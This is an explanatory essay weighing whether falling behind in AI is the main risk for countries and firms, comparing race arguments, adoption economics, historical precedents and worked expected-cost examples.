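# Is falling behind in AI the main risk for nations and firms?

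## What it means to fall behind, and what would make it the main risk

Many governments and executives believe the worst mistake a country or company can make with artificial intelligence (AI) is to fall behind a rival. They expect a country that falls behind to lose military and economic power, and a company to lose its customers. Some critics think the technology itself is the greater danger, because its builders may lose control of it or because terrorists and criminals may use it. Others think AI will change economies too gradually to justify either hurry or alarm. The argument began in about 2017 and became a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies asked for a slower pace and President Trump refused.

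A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, and only a few companies can build one. A model that was at the frontier a year ago may be ordinary now. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a podcast conversation between a foreign-policy scholar and a former head of policy at the Pentagon, distinguishes it from "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI as smart as the smartest humans across a wide range of tasks, but Kahl conceded that people sometimes swap the two terms. According to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications where the law permits, so an official American document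 may now use "Super Intelligence" to refer to an ordinary chatbot. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. A competent and very cheap system could do that without being superintelligent.

### Three ways to fall behind

"Falling behind" in AI can mean three different things. A country can lag in frontier development, which means building the most capable models. A firm, army or ministry can lag in adoption, which means using AI in its own work. An economy can lag in diffusion, which is the spread of adoption through it. A leader in one of these is often far behind in another.

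The United States is the clearest example. American companies build the best models, yet the country ranked 21st for use in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), with 31.3% of working-age people using AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. A quarter later it was still 21st, at 33.0%, according to a Chinese-language news item, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The ranking is rough. Microsoft bases its estimates mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), and it counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as one who uses AI to run a factory. Still, better measurement would probably also show a large gap.

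An organisation can adopt AI on a large scale with a tool made abroad. The government of Abu Dhabi has given 35,000 employees access to Copilot, an assistant made by the American company Microsoft, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). The Pentagon is closer to the reverse. It belongs to the country with the best models, but Kahl jokes that the film that best describes life there is *Office Space*, with people in cubicles using old computers and photocopiers that don't work very well. The same department uses AI to make sense of battlefield data, so one organisation can be ahead in some of its work and behind in other parts.

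China lags at the frontier and leads in one important kind of diffusion. Kahl put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones in November 2025. But by his figures China installed some 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000. On Microsoft's count, meanwhile, only 16.4% of working-age people in China used generative AI early in 2026, slightly below the world average, though the company lacked consolidated data for the country. Whether the Chinese economy is ahead or behind in diffusion depends on whether one counts robots or chatbot users. (In Washington "diffusion" often has yet another meaning, the export of American chips and models to other countries.)

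These distinctions matter for policy because a remedy for one lag may do nothing for another. Giving a frontier laboratory more chips will not help a hospital reorganise its wards, and a country could slow the training of new frontier models while still spreading the ones it has. But frontier progress can also make adoption worthwhile, as it did for some users in South Korea. Microsoft gave newer models' improved Korean as one reason for a jump in use there. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports scores on the national college entrance test of 16 points for GPT-3.5, 75 for GPT-4o and 100 for GPT-5.

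### What makes a risk the main one

A risk is the main one if reducing it deserves priority over reducing the others. That depends on how likely the loss is, how large it would be, whether the loser could reverse it, and whether guarding against it raises some other risk, so showing that the loss would hurt is not enough.

A hypothetical country shows how the answers interact. It earns 100 units of income a year. It has a 60% chance of falling behind its rivals, which would cost it 10 units a year for ten years, until it catches up. It also has a 2% chance of a disaster that would end its income permanently. The expected cost of each danger is the loss multiplied by its chance. Over ten years, falling behind would cost 100 units, for an expected cost of 60, and the disaster would cost 1,000, for an expected cost of 20. A minister with a ten-year plan would call falling behind the main risk,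 because its expected cost is three times as large.

In year eleven, however, the country that fell behind is back at 100 units, while the country that met disaster still has nothing. Each further year adds 2 units to the expected loss from disaster and none to the expected loss from falling behind. The two totals are equal at year 30, so the disaster matters more to anyone who cares about the country's future beyond that point, even though it will probably never happen. It also matters more because a country that has fallen behind can notice its mistake and change course.

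| Danger | Chance | Cost per year | Expected cost, 10 years | Expected cost, 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling behind, then catching up after 10 years | 60% | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Permanent disaster | 2% | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Falling behind for good | 60% | 10 | 60 | 300 |

A permanent disaster is not automatically a greater danger than falling behind. The comparison also depends on the probability of disaster and the discount rate. If the chance of disaster were 0.2%, the two totals would be equal only after 300 years. If a minister counts all future years but discounts them at 5% a year, falling behind is still the greater danger (about 46 units against 40 for disaster). At 3%, disaster is the greater danger (about 67 units against 51).

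People who believe in the race have the last row of the table in mind. If a leader's advantage reinforces itself, so that the laggard never catches up, falling behind does more harm than the disaster over any period.

Suppose that hurrying halves a country's chance of a temporary lag, from 60% to 30%, but raises its chance of disaster from 2% to 3%. Over ten years, hurrying reduces the expected loss from lagging by 30 units and increases the expected loss from disaster by 10. Over fifty years, the reduction is still 30 units, but the increase is 50. The same test applies to caution. A country that slows down is more likely to lag, and it gains no safety if a rival builds the same dangerous system anyway.

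Nobody has reliable figures to replace the invented ones. But the example still shows that the answer depends on whether an early lead lasts, whether slowing down gives that lead to a rival, and whether racing makes disaster more likely.

The size of the loss is also disputed. Chivvis suggested to Kahl that most of what America stands to lose to China in AI is important but not catastrophic, whereas a terrorist attack or an out-of-control AI system could be catastrophic. Kahl answered that the rivalry with China could also lead to catastrophe. His biggest worry about it is a war that starts by miscalculation, probably over Taiwan, and he thinks AI-guided drones could help deter one. If he is right, falling behind in military AI is a loss that a country might not be able to undo. But his argument concerns adoption by armed forces and gives little reason to hurry adoption elsewhere.

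### Behind for whom

Falling behind in AI can ruin a firm but be only a setback for its nation and have almost no effect on the world. A company that adopts AI too late may go bankrupt, which is a permanent loss for its shareholders, but its customers buy elsewhere and many of its workers find other jobs. If many firms fail this way, the nation loses tax revenue and skills, but it usually has decades to recover, unless it loses a war because of the lag.

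For the world as a whole, changes in rank cancel out, because when one country drops to second place another moves up to first. Humanity could still lose if the benefits of AI arrive late, the wrong country comes first, the technology does harm that crosses every border, or someone wins too completely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, names loss of human control and the concentration of extraordinary power in too few hands as two catastrophes to avoid, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. On his account, the decisive lead that a national strategist hopes for is therefore also a danger.

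A delay that protects everyone can be a risk to a firm's shareholders, because the firm may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had to list the risks to investors before it sold shares to the public. It included its own safety measures because they "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

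### How the claim took hold

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era.

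President Biden pursued both safety rules and limits on chip exports. Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI guardrails after taking office in 2025, and in July his officials opened their AI Action Plan by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance", according to Today Headline's *US-China race takes center stage as Trump defines AI policy*. Anthropic had used similar language that March, when it urged the White House to take "decisive action to maintain technological leadership", as Jones reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (2025).

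The split came in 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked the industry to slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, but not to halt development. Altman agreed. Trump replied two days later that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. His claim is close to Putin's remark of nine years earlier. Beijing objected instead to Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips out of China, and its Foreign Ministry spoke of "fearmongering", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

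At the end of September, Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary standards, but these did not satisfy the AI laboratories. On 30 November, Amodei proposed binding law and Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, as Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

### Who holds which view, and what they stand to gain

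Trump and many China hawks in Washington hold that a nation that falls behind in AI will lose power to the one that leads. Software companies, consultants and many chief executives say that slow adopters will lose income and markets to fast ones. Some scientists and laboratory heads stress that delay leaves diseases uncured and other problems unsolved. Safety researchers, and lately some of those same laboratory heads, think that building AI too fast is the greater danger. A number of economists and computer scientists expect transformative change to take decades, which would leave time for laggards to catch up and for regulators to learn.

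Some people hold several of these views at once. Amodei, for example, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and that the industry is moving too fast.

Most of the prominent speakers in this debate have money or office at stake. According to bensviewpoint in *The Paradox of Virtue*, Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that America must win the global AI competition. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. He also warned in 2025 that American rules would make the country lose the race to China. Kahl, who himself favours vigorous competition with China, said that on the public evidence it was "ridiculous" to claim that Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei was close behind. Microsoft, which ranks countries by their use of AI, also sells them Copilot. Chinese officials who object to containment want access to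 the chips.

Calls for caution can also be profitable. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, and that no outsider can verify the delay. The blogger thezvi instead complains, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate".

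Public opinion does not explain Trump's position very well, although he has political interests to protect as president. In the autumn survey that IBTimes UK cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

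## The case that a nation which falls behind loses power

People who call falling behind the main risk to a nation expect the loss of power to last. They think a country with weaker AI would have weaker armed forces, follow rules written by others and depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Some also expect AI to speed up its own development, so that a small lag would grow until the country could not catch up.

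### The argument in its holders' words

Trump wrote in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, as his officials had argued since the start of his term. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vice President Vance (2025) told foreign leaders in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "won by hand-wringing about safety". He also suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted to keep smaller competitors out.

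The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said America must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan compares this race to the space race, but the comparison is a poor fit because the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another two decades after America reached the Moon first in 1969.

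The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, makes the case most bluntly. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, its secretary told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what its operators intend, but the memo doesn't define the word, so the secretary may have meant something looser. The memo also doesn't estimate either risk. But the secretary put test and evaluation on a list of processes from which commanders must remove "blockers", and he gave a new board the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. If he meant "alignment" in the usual sense, the comparison is incomplete, because a weapon that doesn't do what its operators intend is a military weakness as well as a safety problem.

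Anthropic wants a slower pace, yet it makes much of the same case about China. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) imagines two versions of that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them by putting them to use faster. Anthropic worries most about repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, and the company fears AI could do much of that work instead.

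Trump's officials speak of American dominance, whereas Anthropic wants democracies as a group to lead. Anthropic's argument implies that it would hardly count as a loss if France fell behind the United States, though France might disagree.

### Stronger armies and better hackers

AI could give a country a military advantage by shortening the time between seeing a target and acting on it. Armies collect more images and signals than their analysts can read. A model can sort them, pick out what matters and draft a plan, and software can let one soldier direct many drones. An enemy that takes hours to do the same work will give orders that are already out of date. The Department of War wants AI agents to help with everything from "campaign planning to kill chain execution", and to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Anthropic reports that China's army already uses models from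 the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

A lead of only a few months could matter more in hacking than on the battlefield. The owner of a model that finds unknown software flaws can repair its own systems and break into a rival's before the rival knows the flaws exist. It can also leave behind hidden access that may still work after the rival has an equally good model. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure.

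This is the most convincing military example, because hacking needs no new factories or ships. But the advantage is limited because defensive gains, unlike hidden access, spread to rivals. When Firefox repairs a flaw, Chinese users get the repair too.

Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". That may be true of hacking tools, but armies have usually needed far longer to make use of an invention, and sometimes others used it better than the inventor did.

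### Why inventors often fail to profit

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on new technologies at the Pentagon, argues that the advantage from a military innovation goes to whoever can pay for it and reorganise around it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The money needed depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian industry shares the expense. Reorganising is easier for a force that experiments, takes a broad view of its job and is young enough to have few entrenched interests.

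Horowitz uses these two requirements to predict how fast an innovation spreads and whom it helps. An expensive innovation that requires little reorganisation spreads slowly and favours rich states. A cheap one that requires a lot of reorganisation favours newcomers. If an innovation is expensive and also requires a lot of reorganisation, few states can adopt it, and those that master it early may keep their advantage for a long time.

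A country can invent a technology and still fall behind in using it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its admirals mostly treated aircraft as support for battleships, and for years the air force controlled the navy's planes. By the early 1940s the American and Japanese navies were better at carrier warfare. Suicide bombing also spread unevenly, even though it costs very little. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods of their own, never adopted it, while newer groups did.

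AI fits awkwardly into Horowitz's theory because building it and using it make such different demands. An army that could never afford to train a frontier model can rent one, or download a somewhat weaker one for almost nothing. The hard part for the army is then reorganisation. The theory therefore gives some support to the view that an army must hurry to adopt AI, but less to the view that the country with the best model will have the best army.

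People who make the race argument partly agree. The Department of War memo calls adoption rates "decisive variables" and tells commanders to redesign their work as if AI had existed when they first designed it. It also orders them to get the newest models into use within 30 days of public release, which is much easier. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability or performance. This objection is slightly unfair, since the memo also asks for measures of "mission impact". But the department must report speed every month, and an office can meet a 30-day deadline without changing how it works.

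How much a country gains from AI also depends on what it can manufacture. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told senators that America could win at the frontier and "still lose the marathon" if its companies and government adopt AI too slowly. He put China's manufacturing and defence industry at more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times. A model that designs a better drone is worth more to a country that can build a million of them, so China could develop such a model second and still gain more from it.

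### The power to set rules

The countries that sell the most technology tend to set its standards. Once most of the world's programmers write software for one country's chips and models, other suppliers have to make their products compatible. Committees that set international standards often approve what the market already uses, and any country that prefers another system must pay to switch. The company that trains a model also decides which requests the model refuses and how it treats political subjects, and those decisions apply to users abroad too.

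Chhabra expects the leading country in AI to shape the global order of this century, and Anthropic hopes that a long American lead would give democracies time to agree on rules before China has comparable systems. But documents that make the case for racing also contain evidence that a country can make rules without leading at the frontier. Vance complained in Paris that American companies must obey the European Union's laws on data protection and online content. Europe has that power because it has hundreds of millions of customers, and it did not need the best AI models to get it. The White House plan includes a similar complaint, that Chinese companies have influenced international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

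China seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Three days after Washington published its plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's in Shanghai. It focused on international governance, standards and norms, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*. A lead in frontier AI probably helps a country write rules, but so do a large market and patient diplomats.

### Power over countries that buy their AI abroad

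A country that runs its hospitals, ministries and armed forces on foreign AI gives its supplier leverage. The supplier can refuse to sell more chips, close accounts or stop updating a model, or threaten to do so to get its way in an unrelated dispute. Vance warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The White House plan proposes exporting the full "stack" of American chips, models and applications for a similar reason. It argues that allies will buy from China if America fails to meet foreign demand.

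Suppliers already use this power. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other restricted countries, as Chhabra told the Senate. American controls on chip exports show the same power on a larger scale. Buying American technology does not protect an ally from it. The White House plan says that if partners sell China what America withholds, Washington should use secondary tariffs and a rule that extends American export law to foreign products made with American technology.

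Most middle powers are too far behind the AI frontier to compete for the lead, but they can still lose bargaining power. Some have much more of it than others.

Europe buys most of its advanced AI from American companies while regulating those companies more strictly than Washington would like. Vance called it a "terrible mistake" for foreign governments to tighten rules on American technology firms, and Adamson and Madhani (2025) described his speech as a rebuke to Europe. A government that depends on those firms for its public services will find it harder to ignore such a rebuke. But Europe has bargaining power too, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and both America and China need them.

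In Asia, South Korea and Taiwan have similar strengths. Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. Countries in Southeast Asia are more exposed. Anthropic cites a report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres there, on American chips that they could not legally import into China. American law restricts the sale of the chips but not their remote use. Anthropic wants Washington to restrict remote use too. If it does, the host countries could lose large customers because of a decision they had no say in.

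The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on foreign chips. The United Arab Emirates reached its high rate of AI use largely with American technology, and to get it had to choose between the United States and China. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A country can therefore lead in AI adoption and still have little freedom to choose its suppliers.

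Dependence has limits, though. Once a government runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone may download) on its own computers, nobody else can switch it off. Installed chips usually keep working until they wear out or become too slow. A middle power that worries about pressure could reduce its exposure a good deal by keeping such a model in reserve and buying from several suppliers, without trying to build the world's best AI. Leaders also depend on other countries. Chhabra himself complains that Beijing controls licences for the rare earths and magnets that American industry needs.

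### Two earlier leads

HMS Dreadnought entered service in the British navy in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Britain's lead lasted less than three years, until the first German ship of the same kind entered service in October 1909.

The new ship also made Britain's older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than anyone else. Germany could now compete in a class of ship where Britain had only a small head start. Even so, Britain had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones when war came in 1914, and its fleet kept most German warships in port and blockaded German trade. Britain owed that margin to its money and shipyards. In 1909 alone the government decided to build eight more dreadnoughts. Germany, meanwhile, had to pay to widen the Kiel Canal so that its larger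 battleships could pass through.

Britain could not have kept the old order by waiting, because American designers were already planning ships with a similar arrangement of guns and Japan had started one. Going first gave Britain a lead of a few years and spared it from having to catch up. This suggests that a leader in AI may be right to move early even if the lead is short, provided it has the resources to stay ahead afterwards.

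America's nuclear monopoly lasted a little longer, from the test in New Mexico in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Soviet scientists were quicker partly because spies had given them the American design, which their first bomb closely copied.

The United States gained surprisingly little obedience from its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and a few months later Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal. It had only about fifty bombs that summer, and its leaders did not want to start another war. The bomb may have helped to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe while American troops went home, but nobody knows whether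 Stalin would have attacked without it. The bomb probably also hastened Japan's surrender, although historians disagree about how much.

In both precedents, the rival caught up within five years, and the leader's longer-term power came mainly from an economy that could sustain the spending. Neither precedent shows that a technological lead is worthless.

### Why self-improving AI might be different

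AI systems, unlike battleships, might design their successors, which is the main reason to doubt that the old pattern will hold. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so great that its holder could dominate the world completely. A country with such a lead would never have to worry about others catching up.

Anthropic describes how a lead could start to compound. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to train better models with the same chips. Those models then help speed up the next round of research. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so on this account China would fall further behind each year.

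An invented example shows how recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a large one even if both sides had the same number of chips. Suppose each generation of AI would take humans 12 months to research, and each new one doubles the speed of research. The leader needs 12 months for generation 1, six for generation 2, three for generation 3 and so on. The follower starts six months later and works in the same way.

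| Months since the leader began | Leader has reached | Follower has reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Generation 1 | None |
| 18 | Generation 2 | Generation 1 |
| 21 | Generation 3 | Generation 1 |
| 22.5 | Generation 4 | Generation 1 |

The follower is always six months behind, but as generations arrive faster, that lag grows from one generation to three, so the leader has generation 4 while the follower has only generation 1. If the leader can use generation 4 to disable the follower's defences or data centres, the follower will never build its own generation 4, which it would otherwise have done at month 28.5.

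The result depends on what one assumes about the difficulty of research. If each generation is also twice as hard to build as the one before, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty. Every generation then takes 12 months, and the follower is never more than one generation behind. The original version can't be right for long in any case, since it produces infinitely many generations by month 24. Something has to slow it down, perhaps a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. The question is whether that happens before or after the leader has gained a decisive advantage. (Whether AI has begun to improve itself in this way is a separate dispute.)

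The reply also assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader. A spy who stole generation 3 in month 21 would close the whole gap in the table, much as the Soviet spies shortened America's monopoly. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close partly by distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then lose the foreign customers through whom it hopes to set standards and gain influence. People who want America to export its AI and also keep a long lead haven't fully resolved this problem.

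Then the leader must turn its better software into power over people who resist, and do so before the follower catches up. A more capable American research system would not by itself stop China from firing its nuclear weapons, and a rival that expects to lose everything might attack or sabotage the leader first. A democracy may also decline to use its advantage, as the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 suggests. The United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The leader would also have to control its own AI, which is not guaranteed.

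Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", in which a longer lead would give democracies time and bargaining power. This is more plausible than a claim about world domination, but it weakens the case for calling a lag the main risk. In a contest without a finish line, a country that falls behind in 2028 may recover by 2035. In its AI plan, the White House also seems to expect followers to keep advancing. In a passage on weapons and cyberattacks, it says the dangers in today's American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future".

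## The case that slow adopters lose income and markets

People who worry about slow adoption care more about whether accountants and machine shops use AI than about who builds the next frontier model. They expect countries that adopt AI slowly to lose income and firms that adopt it slowly to lose customers.

### How America overtook Britain

The best argument about nations is in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that economic leadership has gone to the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, whether or not they invented them. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is useful to many industries but brings its full benefits only after they reorganise around it. In Ding's account, the gains come decades after the invention, across much of the economy, and go to the country with the most people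 who can put it to ordinary use. He rejects an older theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and profiting from its inventions. In that theory, the gains come early, while the inventor still has a monopoly, and mostly in a few industries.

One of Ding's cases is America's rise. In 1870 Britain was the leading industrial power. By 1914 the United States, but not Germany, had overtaken it in output per person. The older theory does not easily explain this, because German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and German universities trained the best chemists. According to the journalist Chang Che's account of Ding's findings in the *New Yorker*, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

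Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. British engineers built many of the early ones. American armouries used them to make musket parts similar enough that a soldier could swap them without filing. Drilling and grinding are much the same work for a gun as for a sewing machine, so toolmakers who had solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to another. The method spread this way to typewriters, bicycles and eventually cars.

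This took most of a century and required thousands of engineers who were competent rather than brilliant. American colleges trained them in large numbers after Congress gave the states land in 1862 to pay for technical education. Engineering societies also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts. Britain had excellent scientists but gave far fewer engineers a formal education.

Historians have other explanations for America's rise. The country had a huge home market and plentiful resources, and its high wages gave factory owners a stronger reason to buy machines. Wide adoption may therefore have been partly a result of American prosperity as well as a cause.

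Japan provides a second test. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors. It never did. Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster through the American economy, partly because American universities trained more software engineers. But Japan's stock and property markets also crashed in the early 1990s, so slower adoption of computers may not be the only reason.

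If Ding is right, a country should worry less about lagging the frontier by a few months than about a shortage of people who can fit AI into a warehouse or a clinic. But in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) said that his claim mainly concerned long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A hacking tool, for example, can do damage even if very few people use it.

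His history is also less frightening than many speeches about AI. America took decades to overtake Britain, and Britain kept getting richer afterward.

### Governments in a hurry

China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have plans to speed up the use of AI, and China's is the most ambitious. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council (2025), released the AI Plus initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council set targets of more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and expects China to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls the targets "lofty".

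The percentages are also easy to misread because they refer to smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user), not to companies. The devices include AI-equipped phones, cars and watches. In the sentence that sets the target, the State Council doesn't specify what the 70% is a share of. If it meant the share of people who own such a device, China could get much of the way to the target as people replaced their old phones, without any factory changing how it works.

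Later official figures are no easier to compare. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that, according to China's planning agency, AI's penetration of key industries had passed 80%. But Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure for adoption among the larger manufacturers as just over 30%. Both could be true if an industry counts as penetrated once some of its firms use AI, but neither measures how much of the work AI does.

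Many people in Washington believe that China is ahead of the United States in adopting AI, but the American think tank CSIS is unsure. Its report *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* says that surveys comparing the two countries contradict each other. Ding himself argued in 2023 that China was worse at spreading technology than at inventing it.

The practical parts of the Chinese plan fit his theory better than the headline targets. The State Council called for AI education at every level and for rules that tolerate failed trials. China now has more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies can test AI before paying to install it. A follow-up plan for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. In October 2026 the industry ministry added a plan to put AI development platforms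 in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

Beijing hasn't given up on the older theory, however. Its chief planner expects AI-related industries to be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). That is a target for selling AI, while Ding argues that the larger gains come from using it.

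Europe starts from a low base. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) put the share of EU businesses using AI at 13.5%. The EU's statistics office later reported 20% for 2025, so use was already growing quickly before the strategy could have had any effect. The Commission wants firms to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they tackle a problem. According to GMF's *The EU's Adoption Bet*, it offers about €1 billion from existing programmes, spread across the public sector and ten private sectors. Split evenly among Europe's 2.2 million manufacturing firms alone, that would be about €450 each.

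The Commission also encourages companies to build on European products. Independence from foreign suppliers is a reasonable reason to accept some delay, but a firm that waits for a good European product may adopt AI later than if it had bought an American one.

Britain launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. A year later, the government had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions, according to its progress report. That figure counts government actions and does not measure whether firms responded.

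In June 2026, the UK government published a successor, the *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), whose argument closely resembles Ding's. Ministers wrote that most of the benefits of earlier technologies went "to those that adopted most effectively", and they warned that slow sectors could lose ground to foreign competitors. They put more than £200 million into schemes for skills and adoption. They want Britain to be the fastest adopter in the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, though all seven could gain from adopting faster.

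The British papers also cite an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Ministers took this to mean up to £140 billion of extra annual output by 2030. A day later the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, gave the same upper figure for 2035 in her *speech at the AI Adoption Summit*.

Suppose the top estimate is right and the extra growth lasts ten years. A country that starts three years late but still gets ten years of extra growth is, from year three to year ten, about 4% poorer than if it had started on time. The gap closes by year 13, and the delay costs about 40% of one year's income in total. If foreign companies take the best markets before the country starts, and it gets only half the extra growth as a result, it ends up about 6% poorer permanently. *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption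 to drive growth* (2026), from the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, makes the optimistic version of this claim, that rapid adoption can give the country a "lasting competitive advantage".

### Countries that may never catch up

In *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025), the United Nations Development Programme warned that AI could permanently set back poor countries by reversing a long period in which their incomes had been catching up with those of richer ones. Places with reliable electricity, fast internet and skilled workers can start using AI soon. Many poor countries lack at least one of these. A clinic with no power in the afternoon, for example, can make little use of AI.

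Poor countries could also lose the advantage they already have. For decades, they have grown by doing work that costs more elsewhere, such as sewing clothes or answering phones. If a bank in London replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the Philippines loses export income, and faster adoption of AI by Filipino companies would only partly make up for it.

Whether the loss would be permanent depends on what AI can replace and what it costs. Software may take over phone work long before robots can sew a shirt cheaply. Free models and cheap phones could also bring medical or farming advice to people who have always had little of it. China's State Council promised to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities and "bridge the global AI divide". It would presumably welcome their use of Chinese models to do so.

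### When being late ruins a firm

A firm, unlike a country, can go out of business because a rival has lower costs. Suppose two insurers each spend £100 a year on a policy and charge £105 for it. One uses AI to cut its cost to £90 and its price to £97, so it now earns £7 on each policy instead of £5. The other has to match the price and loses £3 on each policy. If the slower insurer has savings of £12 for each policy, it can survive for four years. If it needs two years to install the same software, it loses half its savings but stays in business.

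After that, both insurers have costs of £90, and competition may push the price down to about £95. Each earns £5 again, and customers get the rest of the savings. So a rival's lower costs do lasting harm to a late adopter only if the rival cuts prices enough to take customers, and the late adopter runs out of money or loses those customers for good before it can copy the change. An early adopter that keeps its prices up makes more profit but does little harm to its competitors.

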